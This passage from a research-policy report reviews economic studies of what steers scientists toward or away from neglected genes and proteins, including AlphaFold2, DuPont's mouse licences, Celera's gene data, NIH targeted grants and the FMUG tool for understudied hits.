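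The 41 percent increase in deposits also doesn't contradict Hill and Stein's finding that the total number hardly changed. Mohnen and Gans estimated how deposits for well-predicted proteins changed relative to deposits for poorly predicted ones, which removes any growth common to both. In the raw data, total deposits grew most for the worst-predicted proteins, which Mohnen and Gans attribute largely to better electron microscopes. The adopters' 45 to 49 percent is also a difference between groups of scientists, so it doesn't mean that the field produced that many more structures.

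The conflict between Sun and colleagues and Mohnen and Gans is harder to explain, since both counted structures of new proteins. Part of it may come from how they define "new". A protein that shares 60 percent of its sequence with a solved one can count as novel for Sun and colleagues, while Mohnen and Gans would place it close to existing knowledge. Mohnen and Gans found that first structures became somewhat more common for well-predicted proteins closely related to a solved one, and less common for those less closely related. So scientists may have moved to new proteins, but mostly ones similar to those they already knew.

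The two papers also use different methods. Sun and colleagues compared the whole field with its own past trend, so they could detect an effect on all proteins but might also have picked up the effect of the pandemic ending. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins within the same years, which controls for the pandemic but misses any effect AlphaFold2 had on all proteins equally. But Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among well-predicted proteins, so Mohnen and Gans should have seen it too. Neither paper resolves this disagreement. It seems fairly safe to say that AlphaFold2 did not cause a surge of first structures, and that it may have stopped a decline.

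For a funder interested in neglect, the main distinction is between proteins without a solved structure and proteins that few researchers study. A well-studied protein can lack a solved structure because it is floppy or sits in a cell membrane. Other proteins have a solved structure but hardly any papers, as may be true of some that the Protein Structure Initiative solved. Human proteins make up less than 4 percent of Swiss-Prot, so Hill and Stein's estimate mostly concerns other species. Only Sun and colleagues' result on understudied human genes measures neglect directly, and it covers only papers that use structural information.

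None of these papers tests a program aimed at neglected proteins. DeepMind released predictions for famous and obscure proteins to everyone at the same time, and didn't pay anyone to work on the obscure ones. The studies show what can happen when one kind of information becomes free for nearly every protein. A funder with a list of 300 neglected proteins would still have to find out whether providing a tool for studying those proteins leads scientists to work on them.

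### Where a tool helps most

Sun and colleagues offer a simple model of when a tool moves scientists toward the unknown. Each possible project has a distance *z* from existing knowledge, and a scientist picks the one with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost. If *h*(*z*) is the chance of success, the tool's benefit is

*r*(*z*) = *h*(*z*) with the tool / *h*(*z*) without it.

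If *r* rises with *z*, the tool helps most where evidence is thinnest, so remote projects become more attractive relative to familiar ones. The opposite happens if *r* falls with *z*.

The numbers below are invented. Success is worth 10 for a familiar protein and 25 for a remote one, and either project costs 2.

| Tool | Chance of success, familiar | Payoff, familiar | Chance of success, remote | Payoff, remote |
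|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 6.0 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Helps most with remote proteins | 88% | 6.8 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Helps most with familiar proteins | 96% | 7.6 | 22% | 3.5 |

Only the tool that doubles the chance of success for the remote protein makes the scientist switch. When the costs are equal, as here, a scientist who preferred the familiar protein will switch only if *r* is higher for the remote one, but a higher *r* isn't always enough. If the first tool had raised the remote protein's chance of success only from 20 to 26 percent, its *r* would still be higher (1.3 against 1.1), but its payoff would be 4.5 and the scientist would stay with the familiar protein.

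Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold2 is the first kind of tool, since it can predict structures for proteins with no solved relatives. Their example of the second kind is molecular replacement before AlphaFold2, when it needed a solved relative and so helped most in protein families that scientists already knew. Target 2035's machine-learning models may also be the second kind for now, as they have had particular trouble with understudied proteins.

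Whether AlphaFold2 helps most where evidence is thinnest depends on the kind of evidence. Mohnen and Gans found that the share of a protein it predicts confidently is almost unrelated to the protein's distance from the nearest solved structure, but rises strongly with the number of known related sequences. AlphaFold2 can therefore do a lot for a protein from a large family with no solved structures, and much less for a protein with few known relatives.

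The model also leaves out the substitution that Mohnen and Gans describe. Its tools change only the chance of success, but a prediction can also make success less valuable by revealing part of the answer. If the value of solving the remote protein in the table fell from 25 to 15, its payoff with the first tool would be 4.0, and the scientist would stay with the familiar protein after all.

Mohnen and Gans worry about how this will affect later AI systems, which will learn from the structures scientists deposit now. Those systems would get more examples of known proteins in new shapes or bound to drugs, which are useful, but fewer examples of new folds. A laboratory has little reason to consider this when it chooses its next protein, so Mohnen and Gans suggest that public consortia and grant programs might reward structures from unexplored families. The Protein Structure Initiative did something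 close to this before AlphaFold2 existed.

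## How access and early results steer scientists

Unlike AlphaFold2's predictions, most research resources do not reach every scientist at once. A company or laboratory often restricts who can use them, and results for a handful of genes usually appear years before the rest. A funder can influence both by setting the terms of access and choosing which results to publish and when.

### Engineered mice and DuPont's licences

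In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. One produces Onco mice, which carry an inserted gene that makes them prone to cancer or another disease. The other, Cre-lox, turns a gene off in one chosen tissue or organ. Academics had to sign a licence to use either kind of mouse, as Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) describe in *Of Mice and Academics*. The licence required them to report their progress to DuPont every year, stopped them from freely swapping mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any product that resulted. Very few universities signed. A laboratory could make its own mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

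NIH negotiated an end to these terms for academics, in July 1998 for Cre-lox mice and a year later for Onco mice. Murray and colleagues used the agreements as a natural experiment. Each new type of mouse has a paper that describes it, so they counted how often other papers cited that paper before and after the agreements. Of the more than 2,000 mouse papers in their sample, about a tenth described Cre-lox or Onco mice, and the rest described mice that academics could already get freely.

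Citations to the newly opened mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to other mice, according to *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012), a study of restricted gene data. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The topics also became more varied. Papers citing a given mouse normally introduce fewer new keywords over time, but new keywords multiplied for the Cre-lox and Onco mice once access improved, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) add that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements, which was the main risk of weakening DuPont's rights.

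The agreement on Cre-lox mice removed the legal risk and led the Jackson Laboratory to begin breeding and supplying them. The second agreement, on Onco mice, mainly removed the legal risk, because the laboratory had already been supplying those mice in defiance of DuPont. Citations to Cre-lox mice grew mostly in basic research journals, while citations to Onco mice grew mostly in applied ones. That makes sense if scientists had already risked using Onco mice for basic research but not for work close to a product.

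These results are good evidence that open access brings in new people and new topics. They don't show that the newcomers chose neglected genes.

### Genes under contract at Celera

Williams comes closer to answering that question because she counted papers on individual genes. The company Celera published a draft of the human genome in 2001, at the same time as the public Human Genome Project. The public project put each sequence online within a day. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research but barred them from passing it on, and it required anyone who wanted to sell a resulting product to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. These terms covered 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced, and they lapsed for each gene when the public project also sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

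Between 2001 and 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 papers linking them to a disease or another trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Three percent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

The simple comparison exaggerates the effect. The public project had deliberately sequenced some genes of known medical importance first, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how many papers each gene had before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers to 0.33. She then ran two stricter tests:

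1. She followed the same genes over time. A gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera's terms applied than after they lapsed, which is large compared with the average of 0.24 papers a year for all genes.
2. She compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Their earlier publication records did not predict which year a gene would fall in, so the timing was close to random. Papers on each group picked up in the year of its release.

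In the second test, the yearly number of papers soon evened out, but the genes released in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait several years later. The data are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each year of restriction and never making it up. Across her tests, Williams estimates the loss at 20 to 30 percent.

The terms deterred academics even though they could use the data for free. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to commercialise their work, which would have meant negotiating with Celera later.

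Williams warns that scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. If so, the restriction changed which genes they studied more than how much research they did. That is encouraging for funders trying to redirect research, because it suggests that modest differences in access can influence scientists' choice of genes. But opening up one set of genes may also draw some research away from others.

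### Why gene patents had less effect

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) studied ordinary patents on human genes and found that, on average, they had no important effect on later research or products. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, which avoids comparing valuable genes with genes nobody thought worth patenting.

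The most likely reason for the difference is that a patent doesn't block access. The gene's sequence is public, and a biologist can work on it without asking permission. Williams (2010), an earlier draft of the Celera paper, cites a survey in which scientists commonly worked around gene patents, often by ignoring them, though another survey suggested that the patents had held back some genetic tests. Celera, by contrast, could withhold its data until a user accepted its terms. In the 2012 version, Williams cites surveys of academic biologists suggesting that restricted access to materials, data and software changes what they work on.

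Knockout mice support this explanation. The University of Utah had a patent on the method for making them but never enforced it against other researchers, and the mice were available for roughly the cost of breeding them. DuPont had similar patents and did enforce its terms. Companies and universities can therefore hold patents without harming research much, as long as scientists can get the material and don't expect to be sued. For a funder, promising not to patent a probe is probably less important than making sure someone will send it to anyone who asks.

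### A model of the streetlight effect

Access determines which scientists can work on a gene, and early results affect which gene they choose. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) argues that publishing an accurate result can leave a group of scientists worse off than publishing nothing.

Suppose five scientists can choose among five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.1, so an unknown project is worth 1.9 on average. The scientists choose one after another and can see each other's choices. Everyone then learns what the chosen projects are worth, and each scientist chooses again. Each scientist earns the value of their chosen project in each round, and several scientists can choose the same project without reducing its value.

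If the scientists know nothing about the projects at the start, they spread out and try all five. Each scientist expects 1.9 in the first round. In the second round they all move to the best project found, which is worth 5.6 on average, so each scientist's expected total is about 7.5. The chance that at least one of the five projects is worth 10 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 3. A scientist who takes it twice earns 6. A scientist who tries an unknown project first expects to earn 1.9 in the first round. In the second round, the scientist has a 10 percent chance of earning 10 and otherwise switches to the known project, for an average of 3.7. The expected total is 5.6, which is less than 6, so all the scientists choose the known project and never find one worth 10.

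| What everyone knows at the start | First choices | Expected earnings per scientist | Chance of finding a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five projects | 7.5 | 41% |
| One project is worth 0 | The other four | 6.9 | 34% |
| One project is worth 3 | The known project | 6.0 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | The known project | 20.0 | 100% |

The first and third rows aren't quite comparable, because when one project is known to be worth 3, only the other four could be worth 10. If one of the five is worth 3 but nobody knows it, the chance of finding a 10 is 34 percent rather than 41. Expected earnings are still about 7.5, so the conclusion holds.

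Each scientist has a good reason not to explore. One who did would lose 0.4 on average, but would raise the expected earnings of each of the other four by 0.7, because they would all learn the result. The group would gain a net 2.4. Each scientist would rather someone else did the exploring, which economists call free riding.

In general, a scientist stays with a known project of medium value *M* if

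*M* − *E* > *p*(*H* − *M*),

where *E* is the average value of an unknown project, *H* is the highest value and *p* is its probability. The left side is what exploring costs in the first round, and the right side is what it might add in the second. Here they are 1.1 and 0.7. If the chance of a 10 were 20 percent and the chance of a 0 were 50 percent, they would be 0.1 and 1.4, and exploring would pay. If a 10 were extremely rare, staying with the 3 would be best for the group too. The harm arises only between these extremes.

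It also depends on everyone knowing the odds and on the published value being exactly right. There are only two rounds, so there is little time to benefit from a discovery. There are at least as many scientists as projects, so a group that starts with no information can try every project at once. Scientists are far from numerous enough to do this for 20,000 human genes. A scientist working alone on the five projects would expect to earn 4.9 with no information and 6 if one project were already known to be worth 3, so the early result would help.

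The assumption that scientists can share a project without loss is more reasonable. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that the second paper to report a finding gets about 79 percent as many citations as the first. In a version of the model where only a few scientists can profit from the same project, the others have to explore other projects, and the harm shrinks or disappears.

### The experiment with hidden gems

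Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 180 participants, mostly students, in December 2024. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each of which held a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. Each mountain had a 20 percent chance of holding a diamond, which was worth almost twice as much as a ruby. In some rounds, everyone could see at the start what one mountain held.

Groups earned about 5 percent less when they were shown a ruby than when they were shown nothing. In rounds that contained a diamond, groups shown nothing always found it, and groups shown a ruby were 56 percentage points less likely to do so. Showing a topaz made no significant difference, so the harm came from showing a moderately valuable gem.

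The loss of earnings was small because a ruby is still valuable. Groups that saw a ruby earned more in the first period but lost more than that gain in the second, so a longer game might have produced a larger loss. Participants also explored more than the model predicts. Under the model, nobody should try another mountain after seeing a ruby, but groups tried 45 percent of the hidden mountains, compared with 83 percent when they saw nothing. Participants who were more willing to take risks were more likely to explore.

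The experiment also tested competition by limiting how many players could profit from the same mountain. When the limit was three, a visible ruby no longer reduced earnings, but groups still explored less. When the limit was one, the ruby had no effect on exploration.

The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives roughly as the model predicts. But the organisers set the odds and the prizes, so it can't show that scientists face the same incentives.

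### Diseases with a moderately promising gene

Hoelzemann and colleagues' main example from real research is Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1. Scientists followed it up and did not find the true cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, turned up only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991.

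To see whether this pattern is common, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called scores in the top 10 percent breakthroughs, the next 30 percent medium and the rest low. For each of several thousand diseases, they took the highest-scoring gene that scientists had found before 2000 and checked what had happened by 2019.

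The paper's headline result is that diseases with a medium-scoring gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only low-scoring genes, and that breakthroughs took 2.8 years longer. But its main analysis gives 11 points and 1.7 years. The larger figures match only the results for diseases with more than 25 papers. The estimate also changes a good deal with other choices in the analysis.

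| Version of the analysis | Change in the chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Main analysis (diseases with at least 10 papers) | Down 11 points |
| Diseases with more than 25 papers | Down 16 points |
| Diseases with more than 5 papers | Down 4 points, not significant |
| Early period ends in 1995 instead of 2000 | Down 2 points, not significant |
| Only the top 5 percent of scores count as breakthroughs | Down 2 points, not significant |
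| Scores from 2015 instead of 2020 | Down 5 points, borderline |
| Early period set separately for each disease | Down 9 to 12 points |

All the estimates point the same way, which counts for something, but the true effect could be quite small.

Another possible explanation is that some diseases have no high-scoring gene, so a medium gene is the best available. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked this by looking only at diseases that eventually had a breakthrough. Among these, a medium gene delayed the breakthrough by about nine months, but the difference was not statistically significant.

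The evidence that scientists narrow their search is firmer. After the first medium gene for a disease, the number of new genes per paper fell by 24 percent of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. However, scientists who sensibly follow up a good lead would produce the same pattern.

The effect was strongest, at 17 points, in diseases with few researchers. Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute this to weaker competition. They found no significant effect in diseases with many researchers, but that estimate is so imprecise that the effect there could be just as large. The result also doesn't fit well with the model, in which early results do harm only if there are enough scientists to explore without those results.

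### The test based on similarity to mice

Scientists don't find medium genes at random, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, a source of near-random variation in the cause they wanted to study. Many human genes have a close counterpart in mice, and biologists tend to study these genes earlier because the experiments are cheaper. For each disease, Hoelzemann and colleagues took the genes with a mouse counterpart and calculated what share had medium scores. Where this share is high, scientists are more likely to find a medium gene first, supposedly only because of convenience.

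By this method, an early medium gene lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 points and delays it by 16 years. These effects are implausibly large, and there are at least three reasons to distrust them:

- The comparison group changed. The main analysis compares diseases that had a medium gene with those that had only low-scoring ones. This one compares them with all other diseases, and roughly 85 percent of those already had a breakthrough by 2000.
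- Evidence from mice and rats raises a gene's score. It adds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice as much as any number of papers can add. Similarity to mice therefore affects how good a gene looks as well as when scientists study it.
- The scores date from 2020. If most of a disease's genes have medium scores, fewer of them can have high ones, whatever order scientists studied them in.

A valid instrument affects the outcome only through the cause under study, and this one probably affects it in other ways too. The case for the streetlight effect therefore rests mainly on the model and the experiment, with modest support from the disease data.

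### Releases that widen the search and releases that narrow it

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", meaning data that cover the whole field, such as the human genome sequence, AlphaFold2's predictions and genome-wide association studies. The last of these compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease, and report every region where the two groups differ. Tranchero, one of the four economists, examines such association studies in *Data-driven search and the birth of theory* (2025). Some of the leads from such wide coverage will be false. Hoelzemann and colleagues suspect that overlooking good targets is the bigger danger, but they didn't compare the two directly.

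A data release is most likely to widen the search if it covers both familiar and unfamiliar genes, includes failures, and comes with access to whatever scientists need to follow it up. Failures are useful because they rule out one project without drawing everyone to another. A release is most likely to narrow the search if it shows one or two fairly good leads while the alternatives remain unknown. A very good lead also narrows the search, but scientists lose less by stopping there. The effect can change as data accumulates. The knockout-mouse consortium will provide data across the whole field if it finishes, but with half the genes done, a moderately interesting result could draw scientists away from genes it hasn't tested.

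Hoelzemann and colleagues also suggest delaying the release of intermediate results unless they point to an excellent target. This is probably bad advice for a public funder. The Celera genes show that even a year or two of restricted access can cause a lasting loss of research, and that evidence is stronger than the evidence for the streetlight effect in disease research. Publishing the early results and paying some scientists to look elsewhere would be safer. In the example with five projects, a payment above 0.4 would persuade one scientist to explore, and the group would gain 2.4.

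## Paying scientists to change topic, and where understudied genes are dropped

In the invented example with five projects, a small payment was enough to make one scientist explore. Real scientists who change topic may need new equipment and skills, and they lose some of their advantage as experts. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get them to switch. It studied NIH's requests for applications (RFAs), in which NIH chooses a topic, calls for proposals on it, and sets aside money for the winners. In NIH's ordinary competitions, scientists propose their own topics.

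NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. A director of NIH's mental health institute said that one purpose of RFAs is to open up relatively neglected fields. RFAs cover much more than neglected genes, but they are a good test of whether money can redirect research.

### Measuring the distance to a new topic

Myers compared the text of each RFA with the scientist's earlier papers, using the algorithm that PubMed uses to find related articles. For each topic in a document, the algorithm calculates a weight:

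*w* = *λ* × √(1/*f*)

Here *λ* rises with how often the document mentions the topic, and *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. The algorithm scores the similarity of two documents by multiplying each topic's weight in one by its weight in the other and adding up the results.

If *λ* is 1 in both documents, a shared topic adds 10 to the score when it appears in one document out of ten, and 1,000 when it appears in one out of a thousand. Two papers on dengue therefore get a much higher similarity score than two papers that both mention blood.

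### The price of moving

Myers then looked at which scientists applied to which RFAs. His data contain 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one RFA, and the scientist applied in about one pair out of 1,800. He worked out the price of moving in four steps:

1. Estimate how a scientist's chance of applying depends on the RFA's similarity to their past work and on its purse, the total money on offer.
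2. Use those estimates to predict how many rivals each scientist should expect.
3. Estimate the chance of applying again, this time taking the expected rivals into account.
4. Compare the effect of similarity with the effect of money. The ratio shows how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

Offering more money attracts more applicants, so an estimate that ignores competition understates the effect of money. Accounting for competition raised the estimated effect by about 70 percent.

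Even so, similarity to a scientist's past work had about four times the effect of money. The chance of applying rose by 17.5 in 10,000 when an RFA was one standard deviation closer to that work, and by 4.1 in 10,000 when it offered one standard deviation more money. In the other versions of the analysis that use the same units, the effect of similarity was between three and six times that of money.

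The scientists who respond to an RFA on a neglected topic are also a small group, mostly people who already work on something very close to it. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the RFA's topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers illustrates the size of a shift with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a closely related next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation less similar, which is about average for a new NIH application. According to the appendix to the published article, expected funding would need to increase fourfold to make up for the difference.

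Suppose the dengue project offers an even chance of winning $400,000, about the average first-year award in Myers's data. Its expected value is $200,000, so the other project would need an expected value of $800,000, four times as much, even though both projects are vaccine trials in monkeys. NIH could provide that by guaranteeing the scientist $800,000 or by offering an even chance of $1.6 million.

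The fourfold figure is best treated as approximate. It also appears in the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), but the published abstract describes the amount only as "substantial". The estimate may include more than the cost of changing topic. If scientists dislike RFA topics for reasons other than distance from their current work, or dislike RFAs themselves, the estimate will be too high, and if they like them, it will be too low.

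First-year RFA awards were about 9 percent larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year, and about 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Both differences are far short of four times as much. RFAs presumably attract applicants because some scientists already work on similar topics.

Text similarity may overstate the distance between related genes, such as two kinases, because papers on them can share few rare terms. This may be why scientists took up NIH's small pilot grants for understudied proteins. Grants of that size would probably attract few scientists from distant fields.

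A funder could also make it easier for scientists to change topic by paying for the switch itself. Myers (2019) observed in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that virtually no major funder pays scientists just to change their laboratory's focus. Grants almost always pay for producing results, so a scientist who switches has to learn the new field and deliver papers on it at the same time.

### What targeted grants bought

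RFAs may still be a good deal despite the high price of moving, because NIH may get more research for its money. Myers compared how much winning a grant improved scientists' later work, using an instrumental variable because stronger applications are more likely to win. The table gives his results for the average impact factor of the journals in which applicants later published.

| What Myers adjusted for | Gain from an ordinary grant | Gain from an RFA grant |
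|---|---|---|
| Neither project nor applicant | 8% | 16% |
| Features of the project | 8% | 18% |
| Features of the applicant | 8% | 9% |
| Both, within the same funding competition | 7% | 7% |

The RFA grants' advantage almost disappears once the comparison accounts for who applied. This fits Myers's conclusion that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, and that their productivity may more than offset the extra cost. But none of the differences between the two kinds of grant in the table is statistically significant, so that offset is uncertain. Before applying, RFA applicants had also published about as many papers as first or last author as the other applicants had (an average of 17.3, compared with 17.5). They published somewhat more afterward (10.3, compared with 9.0).

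RFAs therefore look better overall than the cost of getting scientists to change topic suggests. NIH can direct research toward a gap without an obvious loss of quality, provided enough good scientists already work on related topics. The finding is less helpful where no such scientists exist. RFAs also drew a smaller share of new investigators, who made up about 20 percent of applicants, compared with 26 percent in the ordinary competitions.

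### Larger and longer grants

A funder could offer grants that leave scientists freer to explore, instead of choosing the topic for them. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this by surveying professors at major American research universities. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant of random size and length, to spend on any research, and asked how it would change their plans. The professors could answer that they would take more risks, work faster, choose projects less related to their current work, expand existing projects or make their results more reliable.

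Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Professors of all kinds said longer grants would make them less inclined to speed up their work. Larger grants made them more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to try something unrelated. The result for smaller grants is mildly encouraging for schemes that offer small grants to study unfamiliar genes.

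All these effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30 percent larger or longer changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points. The professors were also describing plans for hypothetical grants, so the effects of real grants might be larger or smaller.

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. They assumed that the value of a grant is *A*^*γ* × *D*^(1−*γ*), where *A* is the amount and *D* the duration, and estimated *γ* at about 0.8. An extra year is then worth roughly (0.2 / 0.8) × (*A* / *D*), or a quarter of what the grant pays per year. For a grant of $1 million over five years, that comes to $50,000, which is also the average they report. Few professors would therefore accept much less money in exchange for a longer grant, and those who did might be unusual.

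Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. This agrees with the evidence from RFAs, where the better results seem to come from who applies.

### Hits that never reach the abstract

Many scientists come across understudied genes without being paid to look for them. An experiment that covers the whole genome can produce thousands of "hits", genes with a statistically significant effect. Reese Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, asked at what stage understudied genes are dropped. Experiments might seldom detect them, the scientists running the experiments might leave them out of their reports, or later scientists might ignore them.

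Richardson and colleagues compared the hits from four kinds of experiment with the genes named in the titles and abstracts of the papers that reported those hits. They then checked which hits appeared in the titles and abstracts of papers that cited the original papers.

| Type of experiment | Studies | Hit genes | Named in the original papers | Named in citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens, which disable genes one by one | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
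| Transcriptomics, which measures gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| Mass spectrometry of a protein's binding partners | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
| Genome-wide association studies | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

The low percentages are partly to be expected, because no abstract has room for hundreds of genes, and a list of hits that includes about nine out of ten human genes is weak evidence for any one of them. The scientists' choice of genes matters more. In transcriptomics, the hits had received about as much attention as human genes in general, but the 161 named in a title or abstract were much better studied. Across the four methods, the named genes came disproportionately from the most-studied fifth of all genes. Citing papers mostly showed the same preference or a slightly weaker one.

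The loss therefore seems to happen between the end of the experiment and the writing of the paper. Although the CRISPR screens had the most striking numbers, the genes named from them showed the least bias of the four methods, and those from transcriptomics showed the most. The bias in the CRISPR screens also did not hold when the group measured attention using only papers from before 2003. Eighteen genes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

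Association studies are different because their hits are already well studied. The typical hit had more papers than 75 percent of genes, and the typical hit named in an abstract had more papers than 85 percent of genes. Some of the narrowing toward well-studied genes therefore happens before anyone writes an abstract.

Richardson and colleagues can't tell why scientists dropped the other genes. Some may have tried to follow up an unfamiliar hit and failed because they lacked a good antibody. Others may have named a familiar gene to reassure readers that the experiment worked. Habit is a reasonable guess, but practical reasons like these would produce the same data.

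### Tools, familiarity and citations

To narrow down the reasons, Richardson and colleagues collected 45 measurable factors that other researchers had proposed, including a gene's length, whether it has relatives outside primates, whether anyone has patented its sequence, and whether antibodies for its protein are available. Of these, 33 were associated, in at least one type of experiment, with which hits scientists named.

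The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether Addgene, a repository that distributes DNA to laboratories, stocked a plasmid for the gene. (A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that scientists can use to put a gene into cells.) The most informative factor measured by degree was the number of existing papers on the gene. The plasmid result seems to support supplying tools, but Richardson and colleagues suspect that laboratories deposit plasmids for the genes they already study. Isserlin and colleagues' comparison of nuclear receptors had the same problem with probes. Many of the 45 factors are also correlated with each other, so the analysis can't show which of them a funder should change.

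Richardson and colleagues found that, across the literature as a whole, papers on less-studied genes have typically had more citations since 2001. Scientists might still avoid these genes because they expect fewer citations. Of 602 disease-related subject terms, 29 showed a significant relationship between a gene's popularity and citations, and in 27 of these, papers on less popular genes had more citations. Large-scale methods such as association studies showed no clear relationship, so researchers using these methods have little to gain or lose in citations by naming an unfamiliar gene.

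Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, similarly found that since the mid-2000s, papers that name a gene for the first time, or within a few years of its first mention, have been about twice as likely as other gene papers to reach the top 5 percent for citations. Their citation counts were no more variable than those of other gene papers, so they don't appear to run a greater risk of being rarely cited.

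These results cover only published papers. Edwards had argued that reviewers ask for more experiments when a protein is unfamiliar, so the papers that get published may be unusually strong. A student whose project on an obscure gene produced nothing after three years doesn't appear in the data, so the risk of never finishing a paper could be high even if finished papers are well cited. Richardson and colleagues also couldn't test the effect on careers, where Stoeger and colleagues had earlier found a penalty for young scientists.

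### A tool for choosing hits

Richardson and colleagues turned their list of factors into a free program, Find My Understudied Genes (FMUG). Scientists enter a list of hits and filter it by criteria that suit their laboratory, such as whether a gene has a counterpart in worms or whether a compound acts on it. They can also look for genes that are well known in general but new to research on a particular disease. As the list shrinks, the program shows how many papers exist on the remaining genes, so scientists can see whether their filters favour well-studied genes. The data stay on the user's computer, which should reassure people who worry about rivals seeing them.

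The group used a prototype of the tool to choose the gene *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in connection with ageing. The gene helps cells transcribe long genes, and it becomes less active as mice age. The group therefore predicted that long genes in general become less active with age, and data from several species supported the prediction. They published the result in December 2022, and two other groups published the same finding within about three months. The tool evidently can lead to a real discovery, though others would have made this one almost as soon.

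FMUG targets the stage at which scientists appear to drop unfamiliar genes, and it costs very little. There is no evidence yet that it changes which genes other scientists choose to study. Richardson and colleagues suggest testing the broader idea with a trial in which papers on large experiments would name randomly chosen hits in their abstracts. Researchers could then see whether the named genes attract more work than the other hits.

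### Who pays for the first papers, and what happens next

Stoeger and Amaral cite an earlier analysis which found that NIH had recently provided a disproportionate share of the support for research on new genes, compared with other funders. They interpret this as a partial success for policies such as IDG. But genome research accounted for 49 percent of the papers that named a new gene in the 2010s, and NIH's genome institute is one of the funders that stand out for supporting early work. NIH's large share may therefore be due more to its support for genome-wide studies than to any program for neglected genes.

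Most types of NIH funding do not favour new genes. Of the 112 types in use between 2010 and 2018, only eight supported significantly more early work than expected. These included funding for NIH's own laboratories, research contracts and postdoctoral fellowships. The standard R01 grant was also among the eight, but it supported only 6 percent more early work than expected.

A funder's priorities can also change. Papers supported by the US National Cancer Institute favoured newly studied genes in the 1980s and 1990s, but since 2010 they have favoured genes with a longer research history. Throughout this period, Cancer Research UK has supported more early work on genes than expected. Both organisations fund cancer research, so cancer biology alone can't explain the National Cancer Institute's shift.

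Naming a gene is seldom enough to start a line of research. Stoeger and Amaral followed 3,943 genes that were new or recent from 2010 to 2018. In those years, 42 percent never reappeared in a title or abstract, and another 22 percent appeared only once more. Forty genes accounted for 21 percent of the follow-up. The three most popular were *FTO*, *C9orf72* and *PALB2*, which have strong links to obesity, dementia and cancer, respectively. FMUG might therefore get more genes into abstracts without changing how many genes scientists go on to study.

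### Matching the instrument to the barrier

Money from an RFA mostly reaches scientists already close to the topic. A small grant that requires no preliminary data pays for the first results but does not guarantee that an ordinary grant panel will fund the next stage. Free probes, antibodies and mice remove a practical obstacle for scientists who already have a reason to study the gene. FMUG addresses the preference for familiar names and would do the most good where the tools for following up a hit already exist.

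Career risk is the barrier these instruments address least. Even longer grants encouraged only tenured professors in Myers and Tham's survey, and their jobs were already safe. Students and postdoctoral researchers need jobs after the grant ends, so a funder that wants them to study neglected genes would probably have to pay for positions as well as projects.

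## The objection that neglected proteins are neglected for good reason

Employers may undervalue work on neglected genes, but the genes may also be less worth studying. If most of them do little, or if nobody can study them properly, a funder that pushes scientists toward them is wasting money.

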